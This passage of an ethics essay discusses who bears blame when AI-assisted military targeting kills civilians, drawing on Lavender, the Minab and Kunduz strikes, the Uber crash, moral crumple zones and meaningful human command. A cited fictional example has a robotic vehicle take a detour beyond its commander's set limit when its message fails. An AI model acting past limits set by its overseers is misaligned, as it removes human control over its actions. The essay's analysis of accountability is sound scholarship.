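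The systems in Gaza also seem to have been under closer human control than the machines Matthias had in mind. *The alibi of AI* (Downey, 2025) quotes an Israeli officer known as Colonel Yoav as saying that his unit updated its systems 150 times in ten days during the 2021 war. People who change their software 15 times a day can't plausibly say that it developed beyond their control. But an analyst who used it during those ten days could not have known the error rate of the version in front of him.

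### The person nearest the accident

Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest operator takes the blame. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system and its makers.

One of the best-known examples is the death of Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. She was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona when a self-driving Uber test car hit her. According to Devitt, the software kept reclassifying her, and Uber had made its safety settings less sensitive because they distracted the test drivers. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. A year earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and the driver of this car was on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

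Armed forces can create the same problem when they require a person to decide without making it possible to decide well. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) sets the rule that people should make all the moral decisions and that designers must give them the time and information to do so. Otherwise the person becomes a scapegoat for a badly designed system.

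Devitt calls such people "cooked apples". Unlike bad apples, who kill civilians on purpose, they mean well but work in conditions that prevent them from acting well. Others may blame them unfairly, and they may blame themselves. This self-blame is a form of moral injury, the psychological harm of feeling that one has betrayed one's moral beliefs.

But an operator who had little control can still be at fault. Uber should have expected its driver's attention to wander, since the car did nearly all the driving, but Devitt accepts that she could have seen Herzberg and taken over if she had been watching the road. The analyst had even less chance, since he could not have learned from his screen that the baker was a civilian, however closely he watched it. Calling someone a crumple zone therefore does not settle how much of the blame is unfair, which depends on what that person could have noticed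 and done.

There is also little evidence so far that armed forces make scapegoats of the people who review software's recommendations. Devitt's military example did not depend on such software. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and killed 42 people. Devitt writes that nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems that led to the attack. But according to the history she cites, the military disciplined 12 of the 16 people involved, including a general, so the consequences reached well above the aircrew. The Pentagon punished nobody after the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, and failing to assign blame may be as great a danger as blaming the wrong person.

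### Many people, small shares

It may be a mistake to look for one culprit. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, beginning with the political decision to go to war, and they conclude that "there is no single moral decision maker". Responsibility could then be shared, with each person answering for their own part, or collective, belonging to the organisation itself.

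The political scientist Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt builds on, argues for collective responsibility. She separates real accidents from civilian deaths that result from an armed force's rules, procedures and training. She says armed forces often call the second kind accidents or blame them on a few soldiers, and so leave the rules unchanged. An organisation can admit a wrong, compensate people and change its procedures, which is much of what blame is meant to achieve, even if some philosophers are right that it can't be a moral agent because it can't feel guilt.

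A more serious worry is that everyone's share of responsibility becomes too small to matter. But extra careless reviewers do not make the first ones less careless, so responsibility is not a fixed amount to divide equally. About three dozen people handled the target in Minab, where about 156 people died. Equal division would make each of them responsible for about four deaths, and the military could have reduced that to less than half a death each by adding 360 more people who also failed to check the record.

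In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit listed dividing blame into shares as one of five "mistakes in moral mathematics." If two people push a man off a cliff together, each is fully guilty of killing him.

The worry also arises because operators in such a system are replaceable, as Downey stresses. If the analyst had refused to approve the baker, a colleague might have approved him a minute later. Each operator can then say that his own approval made no difference. But members of a firing squad can say the same, and they still choose to take part in the killing. And the excuse works only if refusal never has any effect, but a written complaint from one analyst might have led somebody to check the program.

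A person far from the attack can still bear a large share of the blame. In the earlier city example, loosening the threshold put 4,410 more civilians on the list. Even if analysts had removed 99% of them, 44 would still have been in danger because an engineer or commander had changed one setting.

Shared responsibility is a useful idea when an inquiry identifies what each person should have done differently. For instance, the engineer should have recorded the age of the data, and the analyst should have reported that he could not check the names. An inquiry that concludes only that everyone was responsible lets people escape blame.

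### The people who chose the arrangement

When many people contribute to an act, armed forces have long made the commander answer for the whole unit. The conditions for blame support this in the baker's case, because the commander set the time limit, could have read the test results, and had days to think about both. Van Diggelen and colleagues call decisions made before a moral problem arises "prior control". Such decisions allow more time for thought, but are made with less knowledge of the situation in which they will take effect. If the analyst's excuse is that he had no time, the next person to question is the commander who set the limit. The same reasoning can lead further up, to ministers who set the timetable of a war.

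Downey, of Birmingham City University, argues that talk of AI helps these people avoid such questions. In his view, it supplies an alibi in two ways. Officials can present a wrongful killing as a miscalculation, which sounds mechanical and unintended. When critics complain that a machine is choosing whom to kill, officials can point to the human in the loop, whose check he calls a "convenient fallacy". Meanwhile, people move the threshold that determines how many names the program produces.

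In the two cases described earlier, officials have relied mostly on the human part of this alibi. The Israeli military says its analysts verify each target and its commanders decide. American officials described Minab as a probable human error. Downey's argument fits these statements if the human checks were as empty as some officers say, but it fails for any unit that made real checks.

Downey weakens his own argument by also writing that AI has an "agentic force" that pushes human decisions aside. If that were literally true, officials would have a real excuse. His charge that they are making excuses works only if people kept control of the system, and his evidence about thresholds and updates suggests they did.

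The strongest objection to blaming leaders is that they may know less than their critics assume. A company may have exaggerated the accuracy of its product, or a commander may have inherited a system he had good reason to trust. Blaming leaders alone could also give everyone below them the excuse that they had followed procedure. A commander who chose an arrangement should have to explain it and help repair the damage, but critics who also blame him need to show that he knew, or should have known, that the arrangement was bad.

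Meaningful human command is an attempt to make the commander's role explicit. Devitt introduced the term in 2023, according to Hepworth and colleagues. She proposed that commanders should specify in advance what an autonomous system may do in different situations, much as patients leave instructions for their medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, and letting them choose the method. The subordinate can be a machine, but the human commander remains accountable for the outcome.

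Their only worked example is fictional and does not involve choosing targets. A robotic vehicle has to take a wounded soldier to hospital. Its commander tells it to notify him, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, the detour would add 7%, and the vehicle's message fails to get through. It takes the detour anyway, the commander later approves the decision, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

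If the soldier had died on the detour, the commander would have had to answer for a choice beyond the limit he had set. At least everyone would know in advance who must answer. But naming someone does not give them knowledge or control, so a commander who can't understand the system could become a moral crumple zone at a higher rank. Hepworth and colleagues also refer to unit-level accountability but do not explain how it fits with the commander's.

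They believe the idea extends to all military AI. For a target list, the commander would have to state more than a purpose such as finding fighters. He could set a maximum error rate, require a separate source for every name and forbid attacks on homes. An analyst given 20 seconds would then have grounds to refuse, because the analyst could not obey both the order to check and the order to hurry.

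### The wrong of being a score

All four positions concern blame for killing the wrong person. A different complaint is that software dehumanises people by presenting them as scores. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, quoted by Downey, calls reducing people to data and then using the data to harm them "digital dehumanisation".

If the only objection to scores were that they are sometimes wrong, better software would remove it. Suppose that two armies each attack the same 100 fighters and harm nobody else. Officers in one army consider each man's file before approving the attack, while officers in the other approve every target scoring above 90 without reading the file. Neither army hits anyone by mistake, so anyone who believes the second army did something worse must object to something other than error.

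In *Lavender Unveiled*, Agenjo says this wrong violates human dignity. He argues that people have a worth no number can express, and that someone whose life is at stake is entitled to have a human being consider their circumstances, with a real possibility that this human will change their mind. He compares killing by score with a life sentence without hope of release, which courts have found to violate dignity because it writes the prisoner off. His objection also applies to people who were never attacked, since Lavender reportedly rated almost everyone in Gaza.

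In this general form the argument is too broad. Soldiers may lawfully shell an enemy regiment without considering its members as individuals, and few people think each member had a right to a hearing. A narrower claim is easier to defend. When an army picks one man out of a city because of whom he phones, and then bombs him at home, it is acting on a judgment about him in particular, and he can reasonably expect a person to have made that judgment.

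The usual reply is that armies killed from a distance and sorted people into categories long before AI. Bomber crews in the Second World War did not see the people in the cities below. Contempt does not require software either. On 9 October 2023, before the army reportedly approved automatic use of Lavender's lists, Israel's defence minister, Yoav Gallant, said that Israel was fighting "human animals". People dispute whether he meant Hamas or everyone in Gaza.

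The reply is right about distance and classification, so Gould and her co-authors needed more support for the word "unprecedented". Distance also does not always make killing easy. Drone crews are far from their targets but see them on video, and Devitt cites research that found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews than in the crews of ordinary aircraft. A 2019 air force study found post-traumatic stress disorder in about 6% of drone pilots. Most drone pilots do not have the disorder, but these findings count against the idea that a screen makes people indifferent.

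A score may have a different effect, because an analyst can approve it without seeing the person. Ramos writes that computers "mechanistically dehumanize targets", since they process pixels and do not see a child. But a computer has no attitude toward anyone, so any wrong lies with the people who let its output replace looking at the person.

The effect of impersonal scores on those people is uncertain. The Israeli officer who said the machine's coldness made his work easier also said, in a passage Downey quotes, that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Impersonal scores might therefore restrain revenge as well as remove hesitation. The experiments on automation bias did not compare reviewers who saw only a score with reviewers who also saw a face or a family.

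Devitt suggests AI could limit the disturbing images that each operator sees, or spread them across a team. She wants operators to feel responsible without being traumatised, and leaves it to each country to decide how much they should see. But the images would show the people an attack had harmed, and an operator who never saw them would have one less reason to doubt the software's next recommendation.

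### Owing civilians an explanation

The baker's relatives may care more about why he died than about how an inquiry divides the blame. Devitt draws on the 2023 Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which treats responsibility as a relation between people. On this view, we have to ask who someone is responsible to, as well as what they are responsible for.

After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, MSF asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible for the 42 deaths. According to the history Devitt cites, MSF never received an answer. The military had punished some of its own people without explaining the attack to those it had harmed. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's family received condolences but no explanation either.

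The baker's relatives could ask why the army suspected him, who decided to attack, what those people checked and what the army has changed since. A proper answer would give reasons the relatives could dispute, which "The program gave him a high score" does not. If the army said that he had changed his phone and address three times, they could reply that he was fleeing the war. If the army then corrected his record and looked for similar ones, their reply could protect other people.

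An army can owe this explanation even when nobody deserves blame. If everyone had taken reasonable care, the baker's relatives would still be entitled to learn that he was a civilian and how the mistake had happened. This somewhat weakens the argument from the responsibility gap. Sparrow was right that the bereaved should have somebody to ask about a death in war, but that person need not be guilty of anything.

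An army that has to keep its list of suspicious habits secret could give the full explanation to an independent investigator and a shorter one to the family. The family would learn less than they asked for, but the investigator would have checked that what they were told was true.
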